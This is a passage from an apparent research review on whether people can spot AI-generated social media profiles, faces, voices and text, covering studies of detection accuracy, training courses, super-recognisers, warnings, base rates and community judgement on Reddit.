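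No single part of a profile helped participants spot the fakes. They rated how suspicious each of four parts looked on a scale from 1 to 10. Posts had the highest average and portraits the lowest, but all the averages were between 4.1 and 5.1. Participants rated all four parts slightly more suspicious in genuine profiles than in generated ones.

Rossi and colleagues expect that people would find fakes much easier to spot if they could open the full profile and read older posts. They did not test this, and studies that gave people more to look at offer only modest support. In *Duped by Bots*, lay participants who judged 50 Twitter personas had modest sensitivity and again leaned towards "human". The researchers did not know for certain which personas were bots and relied on the agreement of two machine-learning models, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right.

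In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer exposure, in which participants spent at least half an hour a day for five days on a mock social network and reported accounts they suspected of being bots. A program trained by trial and error decided when the bots posted, liked and followed. Of the network's 305 accounts, 80 were bots, though most of these started out dormant.

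Participants' average F1 score was about 0.45. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported accounts that were bots with the share of bots that people reported. Reporting all 305 accounts would have given a score of about 0.42, or less if many bots stayed dormant. So five days of contact didn't make people good at spotting bots, even with a bonus for accurate reports. Only 86 of the 225 recruits actively participated, and nobody told them whether their reports were right.

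### Flaws inside one part and between parts

*DeepPhish*, the study with the company merger, is the best source on mismatches because Mink and colleagues controlled which flaw each LinkedIn-style profile contained. Two of the flaws were confined to one part of the profile. Either the photograph had distorted features or accessories, or the biography was repetitive and incoherent. The other two were contradictions between parts. Either a person who looked to be in their late teens or early twenties had six to twelve years of work experience, or the biography mentioned a degree, employer or skill that did not match the rest of the profile.

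Each flawed profile had only one generated part, and everything else came from a real photograph or real résumés. No participant saw a profile with both a generated face and a generated biography, so the study shows only how people react to a generated part alongside genuine material.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the profile described its owner accurately, whether the owner knew the job and whether the owner would make newcomers feel welcome. The trust score is the average of the three ratings. The table compares each flawed profile with the consistent one. Odds are the chance of accepting the request divided by the chance of ignoring it, so an acceptance rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1.

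| Flaw | Effect on trust score | Effect on the odds of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Face too young for the job history | −2.0 points (could be chance) | 43% lower |
| Garbled biography | −7.2 points | 66% lower |
| Biography contradicts the rest of the page | −10.7 points | 68% lower |
| Malformed photograph | −12.3 points | 78% lower |

A contradiction between parts can therefore hurt a profile about as much as a flaw inside one part. Its effect seems to depend on whether people can find an innocent explanation. Mink and colleagues suggest that the young face did little harm because many people on LinkedIn use an old photograph. A biography that names the wrong degree is harder to explain, but unwarned participants still tried. One noticed that a man's legal background didn't fit his jobs and worried about his commitment. After a warning, another participant concluded from a similar mismatch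 that the profile was fake.

The average trust score for all profiles fell from 74.4 without a warning to 68.4 after a warning that some profiles might be AI-generated, and to 63.3 when the warning came with a tutorial on typical flaws. All three averages are on the trusting side of the scale. The warning alone also cut the odds of accepting a request roughly in half, but adding the tutorial produced no clear further drop.

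In a smaller second study, Mink and colleagues also compared their flawed profiles with fake profiles that real scammers had used. Participants trusted the flawed profiles more. A visible mistake in one part of a generated profile may matter less than the overall impression.

### Where people look

Of the participants' explanations, 56% mentioned the job history, 35% the biography, 18% the photograph and 16% the education section. Participants focused most on the job history, although it was the least useful part for judging whether a machine had been involved, because in this study it always came from real résumés and so contained no errors to find.

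Mouse movements support this. Without a warning, the pointer typically rested on the job history for 3.4 seconds and on the biography for 0.6 seconds. After the tutorial, the figures were 1.9 and 1.0 seconds. The share of participants who enlarged the photograph rose from 12% to 40%. Pointer position is only a rough sign of where people look, since many readers leave the mouse still.

When participants described their general strategies, 44% of those given no warning said they tried to judge the person's character or ability, and 16% said they looked for inconsistencies. After the tutorial, 16% judged the person and 43% looked for inconsistencies. The unwarned participants who looked for contradictions mostly wanted to know whether the owner was exaggerating. They treated the profile as a job application from a real person, which is sensible for most profiles but leads readers to mistake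 a machine's errors for character flaws.

Participants who looked for signs of AI sometimes saw them in genuine material. In 14 of 572 responses to profiles with real photographs, participants attributed something in the picture to AI. One thought a woman's shoulder was anatomically impossible, but it belonged to someone next to her. Another suspected a glint on a tooth, which was probably a filling. In 17 of 570 responses, participants saw AI errors in text that had no major mistakes.

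Some of the supposed mismatches came from stereotypes. Mink and colleagues gave profiles gender-neutral names at random, and participants objected to a Black woman called Chris or Alex and to a white man called Lee. These objections were rare, but they would have counted against real people with those names too.

### Real profiles that people call artificial

*It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real* (Mink, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by a partly new team, measured how often this happens and to whom. The researchers collected 160 LinkedIn profiles from consenting owners, who chose pseudonyms to suit their own race and gender. The 695 participants were Black women, Black men, white women and white men in similar numbers. Each read a short explanation of generated text and images, then judged 23 profiles, the first five for practice.

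Participants rated how far they agreed that each profile was "artificial and generated by a computer", on a six-point scale with no middle option. All the profiles were real, so every "agree" was a mistake. Participants called 40.8% of them artificial.

The researchers wanted plenty of mistakes so that they could compare groups, and asking people to look for fakes encourages them to find some. The 40.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real people face this suspicion elsewhere. Rossi and colleagues' participants also knew that fakes were present, but they called only about 20% of genuine accounts bots. The differences between groups are more informative because everyone did the same task.

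Each participant saw only the biography text, only the photograph and first name, or everything together. The table gives the share of real profiles that participants called artificial.

| Owner of the profile | Text only | Photograph, name and text | Photograph and name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 44.3% | 36.3% | 28.4% |
| Black men | 45.2% | 41.7% | 34.3% |
| White women | 43.0% | 41.6% | 41.9% |
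| White men | 44.5% | 45.8% | 43.6% |

Participants who read only the text treated the four groups alike. Those who saw only a photograph and a name were much less likely to call Black owners artificial, and the gap between Black women and white men was about 15 percentage points. Among those who saw the whole profile, that gap was about 10 points, and it was the only difference between groups that remained statistically significant. The text seems to have made the judgments fairer by diluting the influence of the photograph, as a biography of equal weight does in the arithmetic above.

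Participants made fewer mistakes with just the photograph and name than with the whole profile. Averaged over the four groups, they wrongly suspected 37% of profiles from the photograph and name, 41% from the whole profile and 44% from the text. But none of the profiles were generated, so a lower error rate may mean only that people were more willing to answer "real", and it can't show which version helps them tell real profiles from generated ones.

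When participants saw only a photograph and a name, they also suspected a smaller share of owners who shared their race and gender (33.1%) than of others (38.4%). The difference was not significant when profiles included text. Connection requests on LinkedIn show mainly a photograph and a name, so Mink and colleagues recommend adding text to them.

Some participants' explanations suggest why Black owners drew less suspicion. A few believed that AI has trouble with Black faces and hair, so a good picture of a Black person was probably real. This had some basis for StyleGAN2, whose White faces passed as real more often than its other faces. Participants also expected attackers to pick attractive or high-status characters. Such stereotypes could easily work against Black owners in another setting, or once people change their minds about what AI does well.

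Other rules contradicted one another. Some participants suspected a machine because the grammar was perfect, others because there were mistakes. Some doubted a profile because it did not fit the career it described, while one doubted a nurse's profile because it fitted too well, listing skills such as CPR that any nurse would have. When people apply rules like these to a profile with several parts, each additional part gives them another chance to become suspicious for no good reason.

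One participant found a profile slightly off because they thought few Black men were called Adam, and another was suspicious of a Black man called Barack because the name fitted too neatly. The profiles' owners had chosen both names themselves. A mismatch between a face and a name is a weaker clue than a mismatch between a biography and a job history, because it depends on which names the rater expects people of a certain race to have.

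### A complete account from 2026

The generators in *DeepPhish* and in Rossi and colleagues' study were old by late 2026. Participants in the 2024 study saw no generated profiles, but their ideas about AI date from that period.

In a June 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues used a recent model and showed participants a profile with ten illustrated posts, which is much closer to a complete account than a single post. Participants could look for contradictions between the biography and the posts, between captions and pictures, and between posts. Besides scoring consistent identity and plausible lifestyle, they rated the match between captions and pictures 3.76 out of 5 on average and continuity across posts 3.66.

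The accounts seem to have been fairly coherent. But raters had no real accounts for comparison and weren't asked whether a person or a machine had made the ones they saw, so the ratings don't show that people would mistake them for real accounts.

When participants judged the origin of single photographs, they again leaned towards "real". On the study's weighted measure, where random answers average 0.375, they scored 0.51 for real photographs and 0.37 for generated ones. Of the 104 participants, 25 gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pictures. Participants had first browsed a synthetic account, which may have influenced their idea of what an ordinary picture looks like.

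| Study | What participants saw | Generated parts | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepPhish* | A full LinkedIn-style page | One part per flawed profile, from GPT-2 or StyleGAN2 | Trust, and whether to accept a request |
| Rossi and colleagues | Portrait, name, handle and one post | All of them, with a StyleGAN face and a GPT-3 post | Bot or human |
| Mink and colleagues (2024) | Text, photograph and name, or everything | None | Whether the profile was artificial |
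| Peng and colleagues | A profile with ten illustrated posts | All of them, with text by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Realism of the account, origin of single photographs |

None of these experiments asked people to tell real whole profiles from ones generated by a current model, so it is unclear whether mismatches still help people spot the generated ones. GPT-2 produced contradictions easily, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each user's posts from a single list of 28 attributes, which should prevent many of them. Small contradictions might still build up over dozens of posts, or people might become suspicious of an account because everything in it fits together.

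The 2024 study has a suitable design because it randomly assigned people to see the text, the photograph and name, or the whole profile. Adding generated profiles would show how people's ability to tell them from real ones, and not only their suspicion, changes as they see more. Researchers would need about 1,500 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% accuracy with one part and 60% with the whole profile.

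## Who is better at it, and can people be trained?

Some participants in these tests score far above average. In a test of 20 or 50 items, a few will do so by luck, so one high score is poor evidence of talent. Researchers get better evidence by choosing people for another skill beforehand and then testing whether they also recognise generated items.

### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers have an exceptional memory for faces, and forensic services use some of them to identify people. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* studied people who had scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on three or more tests of remembering and matching faces. They judged 80 photographs and 80 faces generated by StyleGAN3, one at a time.

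Super-recognisers, who have exceptional face memory, identified 41% of the generated faces, compared with 31% for paid online participants and 30% for unpaid volunteers with ordinary face memory. Both comparison groups had a d′ of about −0.5, which means they showed hyperrealism, judging generated faces to be real more often than real ones. Super-recognisers avoided this mistake, but their average d′ of 0.02 means they could not tell the two kinds apart. In a side-by-side test with different participants, super-recognisers picked the generated face over the real one 54% of the time and the comparison groups 42%.

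Extra care doesn't explain the super-recognisers' advantage. The unpaid volunteers spent about as long on each face as they did (2.3 seconds against 2.2), but did no better than the paid participants, who spent 1.6 seconds.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and the Australian National University (ANU) also found that super-recognisers had an advantage. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes the advantage as modest and reports that some people with ordinary face memory beat super-recognisers. James Dunn of UNSW says in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* that some of the very best performers were not super-recognisers. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), he suggests that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a separate talent. To confirm that, researchers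 would have to retest the top scorers with new faces and see whether they still score highest.

A Taiwanese study, *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*, found that people who reported less trouble recognising faces in daily life were better at identifying real faces as real. This is weaker evidence, because people who answer "real" more readily will also get more of the real faces right.

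### From faces to voices

People who are good at judging portraits may have no advantage with other material. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 40 faces and 40 voice clips. Half of the faces came from Adobe Firefly, and half of the voices were clones of real speakers. Participants judged 65.5% of the faces correctly (d′ = 0.85) and 54.0% of the voices (d′ = 0.20).

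People who did well with faces did hardly any better than others with voices. The correlation between the two d′ scores was about 0.15 and not significant (p = .053). Ivory and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a general ability to detect generated material.

The test was too short to rule out a modest shared ability. If all listeners had been equally able, chance would have given their voice scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.45. Most of the differences between listeners were therefore probably noise. Even if both tasks used the same skill, the measured correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.4. Still, an employer can't safely assume that someone who is good at checking portraits can also vet a phone call.

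### Age, devices and confidence

Older participants were less accurate in Kim and Kim's experiment with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits, where the average score was 85%. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 among computer users. At those rates, a 60-year-old would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old on a phone and 7 points below on a computer. On phones, accuracy fell more steeply with age for ChatGPT's portraits, which were harder to recognise, than for Imagen's.

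Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men. Computer users showed no such gap, but few of them were over 40, so the experiment can't show whether the device matters. Older adults were also more inclined to judge generated faces as real in the University of Florida's brain-scanning study. But in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, readers over 50 did slightly better with biographies than younger readers.

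In Kim and Kim's study, more confident participants were more accurate, and the correlation was stronger on phones (0.41) than on computers (0.27). Confidence and exposure to AI-generated media together accounted for about a fifth of the link between age and accuracy on phones. Participants rated their confidence after the test, so older people may have felt less sure because they had noticed they were finding it hard, and these results don't show that encouraging them would help.

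Ivory and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every answer to check whether people knew which of their answers were right. They measured the chance that a correct answer was given with more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means no insight. The result was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. Average confidence was slightly higher for correct answers about voices than for wrong ones, but by either measure listeners had very little idea when they were right. Participants were as confident about voices as about faces, and those who felt sure about one usually felt sure about the other.

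In Miller and colleagues' experiment with StyleGAN2 faces, the people who mistook the most fakes for real faces were more confident about them. Confidence probably rises with accuracy only when people's impressions of what looks real are correct. For example, someone who thinks a well-proportioned face must be real will be confident but wrong when a generator makes well-proportioned faces.

### Readers who use language models every day

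For text, experience with language models may matter more than age or general knowledge of technology. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had annotators label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or generated. The generated ones came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the annotators frequently used such models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. They had no special training and got no feedback. They did better than most detection programs, even when the researchers had paraphrased the generated text or reworked it to sound more human.

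A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if each is usually right and their mistakes are independent. Five such readers would each need to be right only about 93% of the time for their vote to be wrong once in 300 articles. But 93% is still far above the 50% to 52% accuracy of ordinary readers of short biographies.

Voting helps only if most individual answers are right. Five ordinary raters who each picked the StyleGAN3 face 42% of the time would be right about 35% of the time by majority vote. In two earlier studies of generated faces, pooling answers improved accuracy in one and gave ordinary observers no advantage in the other.

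Part of the gap between expert and ordinary readers must come from differences in the texts. Articles are longer than Jakesch and colleagues' biographies, and they were written by chat assistants whose habits frequent users see every day. Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on particular words, though they also noticed more complex features. Because the words that models overuse differ, these readers probably have to keep using new models to maintain their skill. It is unclear whether frequent use creates the skill, because people who choose to write with these models may already have been attentive readers.

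Short courses have helped less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55% in an earlier experiment. Students in a study by Ippolito and colleagues did better, judging about 71% of full GPT-2 passages correctly after going through ten examples. But GPT-2 is an older model, and the students weren't randomly assigned to training, so they may have been better readers than the crowd workers from the start.

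### Teaching people to look for flaws

Most training in spotting synthetic portraits shows people the mistakes that generators make. The researchers who tested super-recognisers gave new groups about five minutes of training. Participants saw six flawed StyleGAN3 faces with notes such as "This face has a 'middle tooth'". They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each one, and looked at the flawed faces again. They took the test immediately afterwards, and the researchers compared their results with those of untrained participants.

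In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues had 184 participants judge 16 faces, then 16 others. Between the two sets, 95 participants were trained to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for odd skin, accessories and backgrounds. The other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break. The generated faces came from a StyleGAN2 service and a diffusion model.

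The detection rate rose by about 20 points in both experiments. The table shows how much of that rise came from better discrimination (d′) and how much from a greater readiness to answer "generated" (a fall in c). Rehman and colleagues report only average rates, so the d′ and c in the last two rows are calculated from those averages.

| Group | Generated faces recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
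| Super-recognisers, without and with the course | 41%, then 64% | 0.02, then 0.74 | 0.32, then −0.02 |
| Paid participants, without and with the course | 31%, then 51% | −0.49, then −0.07 | 0.34, then 0.00 |
| Rehman's trained group, before and after | 57%, then 79% | 0.94, then 1.15 | 0.30, then −0.24 |
| Rehman's coffee-break group, before and after | 58%, then 58% | 0.99, then 0.99 | 0.30, then 0.29 |

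The five-minute course improved discrimination. Super-recognisers caught many more fakes, though judging by their averages they still mistook a little over a third of the real photographs for generated ones. The course removed the hyperrealism effect for ordinary participants, but only raised their accuracy to chance. With pairs of faces, where a tendency to answer "generated" can't help, trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time and trained ordinary participants 48%.

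Some of the gain may have come from greater care, because people who took the course spent nearly twice as long on each face. The comparison groups did nothing in place of the course, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about flaws from the effect of being more wary.

Training mainly made Rehman and colleagues' participants more suspicious. They caught more fakes, but the share of real faces they rejected rose from 22% to 37%. Their overall accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, while the coffee-break group stayed at about 68%, but the groups did not differ significantly afterwards (p = 0.08). Participants did get better at telling StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, with d′ rising from about 0.1 to 0.7. For diffusion faces, d′ stayed at about 2.0 because people had already recognised 89% of them before training. Each of these figures depends on only four generated pictures before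 the break and four after it.

Other attempts at training also had mixed results. In Nightingale and Farid's study of StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy was 48% without training and 59% in another group that saw examples of flaws and got feedback throughout the test. A 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues, described in the introduction to the super-recogniser study, compared three methods. One group saw labelled generated faces, another read advice about flaws once, and a third read the advice and got reminders during the test. Each group scored about 60%, compared with 51% for people without training, but the differences were not significant. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one method, but it doesn't show that all three were useless.

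### When the flaws disappear

Training people to spot flaws can work only if the images contain those flaws. In research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces, training helped when researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the pictures. It failed in a study where researchers had removed such traces and taught people to look for smooth skin and other subtle signs.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued the visible flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators. Odd teeth were fairly common in StyleGAN3's faces, but the annotators found none in faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, so learning to look for a middle tooth would not help someone spot a ChatGPT portrait. Hair merged with the skin in more than half of StyleGAN3's faces and at most a fifth of GPT-5's. Overly smooth hair was common in GPT-5's faces and absent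 from StyleGAN3's. A different person labelled each generator's faces, so small differences between the generators may reflect the annotators.

Macdonald (2026) points out in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* that clues can also disappear with a software update or a different prompt. A fraudster can also avoid them by generating a dozen portraits and keeping only the best.

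### Learning from the whole face

Amy Dawel's group at ANU trained people to use their general impressions of faces. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants tried to pick the one generated face out of three, a test where guessing would score 33%. Their average score rose from 40% to 80% after training, and every participant improved. The test faces were different from those used in training.

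The method builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that people can judge how symmetrical or memorable a face is but draw the wrong conclusion about whether it is real. Participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They knew which faces were generated, but had to work out for themselves that StyleGAN3's faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The course takes about thirty minutes according to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, and about an hour according to *People can learn to spot AI faces* by Dawel, Mah and colleagues.

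This gain was in sensitivity. One face in every set of three was generated, so greater suspicion alone would not have raised scores. Under the standard model, the average scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 before training and 1.65 afterwards, a much larger improvement than from either course on flaws. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy after training, but not before.

A control group that took the test twice without training showed that practice with the test was not the cause. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada got equally strong results with new participants, and the training also worked online. Neither check shows that rating the six qualities was the important step. Participants also saw about 100 labelled faces, which alone might teach people a good deal. To find out, researchers would have to give a second group the same labelled faces without asking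 them to rate the qualities.

The training and the test both used faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator. Dawel and colleagues hope general impressions will remain useful for longer than particular flaws, because they expect generators to keep producing average faces. Ivory and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. Their participants rated Firefly's faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than the photographs (3.18 against 3.05 out of 5), so anyone who had learned from StyleGAN3 that a distinctive face is probably real would be misled. Relying on smooth skin was associated with higher accuracy on Firefly's faces, although smooth skin had hardly distinguished StyleGAN2's faces from photographs. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the group still has to find out whether the training works for other generators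 and how to make the benefits last.

### Several generators and five months

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing training that keeps up with new models. Their 524 participants judged faces from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, another GAN called GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. The researchers compared a general course on visible flaws with courses that were each about a single generator. Accuracy rose significantly in most conditions, and the single-generator courses generally gave larger average gains.

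That advantage is hard to use when checking profiles, because portraits aren't labelled with their generator. The general course is more practical. Guo and colleagues built it from the flaws of the same five generators, so a good result shows that training can cover several known models but is only weak evidence that it would help with an unfamiliar one. They also found that faces from newer generators were not necessarily harder to recognise, which fits the high scores in Kim and Kim's experiment.

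The benefits of training can last. Seabrooke and colleagues, cited in the super-recogniser study, found a large improvement that held for at least 20 days. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline in accuracy. However, about a third of the original group did not return, and those who did may have been the most interested. They may also have seen many more generated pictures since the training, which could have kept their skill up even without it.

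## Do test results hold on real platforms?

People scrolling through a social network see profiles under different conditions from raters in a test. Nobody has told them that some of the profiles are fake, and far fewer than half are. They also tend to glance at a profile, while a rater studies it. But they can look beyond a single photo or text, for example by searching for the photo elsewhere or reading the owner's older posts. Researchers have evidence on all of these differences, though much of it comes from conversations and videos.

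### People who get no warning

The conversation experiment in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* had only 21 participants, all women, who talked to a chatbot or a human experimenter. Accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without one. Even if each figure is based on all 21 participants, the 95% intervals are about 64% to 95% and 32% to 72%, so the true gap could be much smaller than 33 points. A warning may also help more in a conversation than with a profile, because a suspicious person can ask questions that a machine answers badly.

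*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports a much larger experiment with no warned group. In it, 786 people worked on tasks in online groups of three without knowing that some of their teammates were AI agents. When asked afterwards, they judged 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the real people to be AI. That gives a d′ of 0.12, with an interval that just includes zero.

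The conversations contained usable clues, since a program could distinguish AI agents from people with high accuracy. Participants also rated the AI agents as slightly less human than the people (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale), so they sensed a small difference, but it seldom led them to identify an agent as AI. The researchers conclude that people were uniformly poor at the task, but each person judged only two teammates, which is too few to rule out that some people were good at it.

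Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake Detection With and Without Content Warnings*, found that 32.9% of unwarned viewers who saw a deepfake (a video made or altered with machine learning) noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of viewers who saw only authentic videos. About a third of people seem to find something odd whether or not the videos they watch include a deepfake.

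Other viewers were warned that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, and 21.6% of them picked only the deepfake. Picking one video at random would succeed 20% of the time. This scoring understates what viewers noticed, because it gives no credit to those who picked the deepfake along with a genuine video. Still, the warning led most viewers to mistake at least one genuine video for a deepfake.

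Warnings had mixed effects with faces too. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which telling viewers to expect synthetic faces improved only some of their classifications. In *DeepPhish*, warnings made participants less likely to accept flawed profiles, but many were still willing to connect.

### When fakes are rare

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, varied the share of fakes in a test where participants watched short clips of single faces and called each one real or fake. When half of the clips were fake, participants caught 73.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28.1% of the real clips. When one clip in five was fake, another group caught 54.8% of the fakes.

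The second group had become more reluctant to answer "fake", but not significantly worse at telling the clips apart. Such reluctance also makes people less likely to call real items fake. If the group's sensitivity stayed the same, its false-alarm rate would have fallen to roughly 13%.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 2,215 participants. The share of fabricated speeches had no statistically significant effect on how well people told them from real ones. This is compatible with Josephs and colleagues' result, in which the rarity of fakes changed how readily people judged something to be fake but not how well they told fakes from real items.

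A rate of one fake in five is still far higher than most people encounter. Research on visual search suggests that the effect of rarity is general. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, note that observers frequently miss rare targets such as weapons in bags and abnormalities in medical scans.

Josephs and colleagues also told participants after every clip whether they were right, so they could learn how rare the fakes were. People on a platform seldom get this feedback. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão suggests that people overrate their skill because they remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them.

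### How common generated portraits are

Two research teams have counted generated portraits on Twitter, now called X. Both looked only for faces from GANs such as StyleGAN.

Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, collected the profile pictures of nearly 15 million Twitter accounts that posted during nine days in March 2023. They trained a classifier on faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows a new StyleGAN2 face at every visit. They first uploaded these faces to Twitter and downloaded them again, so that the classifier would learn from images the platform had compressed. The classifier flagged 7,723 profile pictures as generated, or 0.052% of accounts. The researchers estimate that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were photographs and that the classifier missed about 3% of the generated faces.

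Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, searched 254,275 accounts active on one day in June 2023 for portraits with the eyes in the position where these generators always put them, then checked the candidates by hand. They estimate that between 0.021% and 0.044% of accounts had a generated face, or around 10,000 daily active accounts.

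Yang and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, and Ricker and colleagues' figure is best read as one too. Both methods rely on patterns typical of one family of generators and would probably miss most portraits from ChatGPT or Midjourney. The data also predate the wide use of those tools for portraits, so the current share could be much higher. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of deception on social media, still relies on these two estimates.

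The share of generated pictures is far higher in some places. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that 12.33% of the images in X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated, though these were not profile portraits. A tenth of the people who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of them.

The relevant figure for a user is the share of generated profiles among those that approach them, and fake accounts may approach strangers more often than real ones do. If accounts with generated portraits made up 0.052% of all accounts and each sent 20 times as many connection requests as an ordinary account, about one request in 100 would come from them. No study in this area has measured the share among profiles that approach users.

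### What a flag is worth

The calculation needs a base rate *b*, a detection rate *D* and a false-alarm rate *F*. The share of flagged profiles that are really generated is then

*b* × *D* / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

Kim and Kim's high-scoring participants had a detection rate of 84.7% and a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. If people this good looked at 10,000 profiles, 100 of them with generated portraits, they would flag about 85 of those 100 but also about 1,416 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about one in 18 flagged profiles would have a generated portrait.

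| Share of profiles that are generated | Generated profiles flagged, per 10,000 | Real profiles flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flagged profiles that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052% (Twitter, 2023) | 4 | 1,429 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 85 | 1,416 | 5.6% |
| 12% (about the share among election images) | 1,016 | 1,258 | 45% |
| 50% (the usual test) | 4,235 | 715 | 86% |

Even at a base rate of 12%, more than half of the flagged profiles belong to real people. People who do impressively in a balanced test therefore make mostly false accusations on a platform. Their "real" verdicts are more dependable. At a base rate of 1%, only about one in 560 of the profiles they judge real has a generated portrait.

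People could make each flag more likely to be correct by flagging less. Kim and Kim's two rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. Raters with that sensitivity who wrongly flagged only 1% of real portraits would catch about 41% of the generated ones and miss the rest. If 1% of portraits were generated, about three in ten of their flags would be correct. Josephs and colleagues' participants flagged less readily when fakes became rarer, which is sensible even though it lowers the detection rate.

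People tend to doubt the same photographs, as Kramer and colleagues found, so a second viewer often repeats the first one's mistake. If another person with the same skill independently flagged the same profile, the chance that it was generated would rise from 5.6% to about 26%. Because viewers share mistakes, the actual rise is smaller.

### Short looks and distraction

In Josephs and colleagues' experiments, people caught 73.3% of the fakes when they had no time limit and 65.3% when they saw each clip for only two seconds. The limit was mild, since people in the unlimited group typically answered after 2.8 seconds. People who had to count odd digits while watching caught 67.4%, and those who watched heavily compressed video caught 65.5%. Unlike rarity, all three conditions reduced people's ability to tell real clips from fake ones.

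Participants in Kamali and colleagues' study were also worse at spotting generated still images when they had less time to look. Portraits in a feed are much smaller than those in experiments, and nobody in these studies was scrolling for another purpose, so detection probably drops further on a platform.

Accuracy fell less for pooled answers than for individual ones. When Josephs and colleagues took the majority answer for each clip, it was right 84% of the time under standard conditions and 80% to 82% of the time when fakes were rare, clips were short or viewers were distracted. Only compression lowered the majority's accuracy much, to 72%.

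### Judging together on Reddit

People on a platform can also discuss what they see. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members decide together whether pictures, videos and sound clips are real. In posts tagged "guess", the poster already knows the answer and challenges the others to find it.

A bot asks the submitter for the answer in a private message. After 12 hours, it publishes the answer and a score for how strongly the comments leaned towards AI, so commenters can't see either before then. The paper calls these answers verified, but they are the submitters' word, and submitters answered for only 329 of 898 posts. Elmas could compare the answer with the score for 285 posts.

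The community was right about 72.3% of the 285 items. Always answering "real" would have scored 58%. Members caught 95 of the 119 AI items but also called 55 of the 166 real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary profiles, because submitters pick items they expect to be hard, including real scenes that look fake.

Discussion seems to have helped somewhat. Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, while in posts with at least four such comments, the majority was right 85% of the time. But only 27 posts had that many, and popular posts may be easier to judge.

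Members rarely checked where an item came from. Of 10,745 comments that gave reasons, 70.5% pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd hands or a warped background, and 3.9% cited an outside source such as a reverse image search. The forum forbids posting the answer to a "guess" post, which discourages such searches. Outside sources appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. The share is higher partly because a summary of six comments has six chances to include an outside source, but one successful search is also enough to inform everyone who reads the thread.

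Checking outside sources also confirms that people are real more often than it shows that they are fake. Commenters who cited an outside source concluded that the item was AI only 31.7% of the time, compared with 53.1% for all comments. Finding an older copy of a photograph on its owner's page is good evidence that the photograph is real, but finding nothing is weak evidence that it is fake, because searches don't find most people's private photographs either.

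Members became more suspicious over the year. Their odds of calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month, but they also caught slightly more of the AI items, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Elmas acknowledges that better generators or a different mix of posts could also have contributed.

### The cost of suspicion

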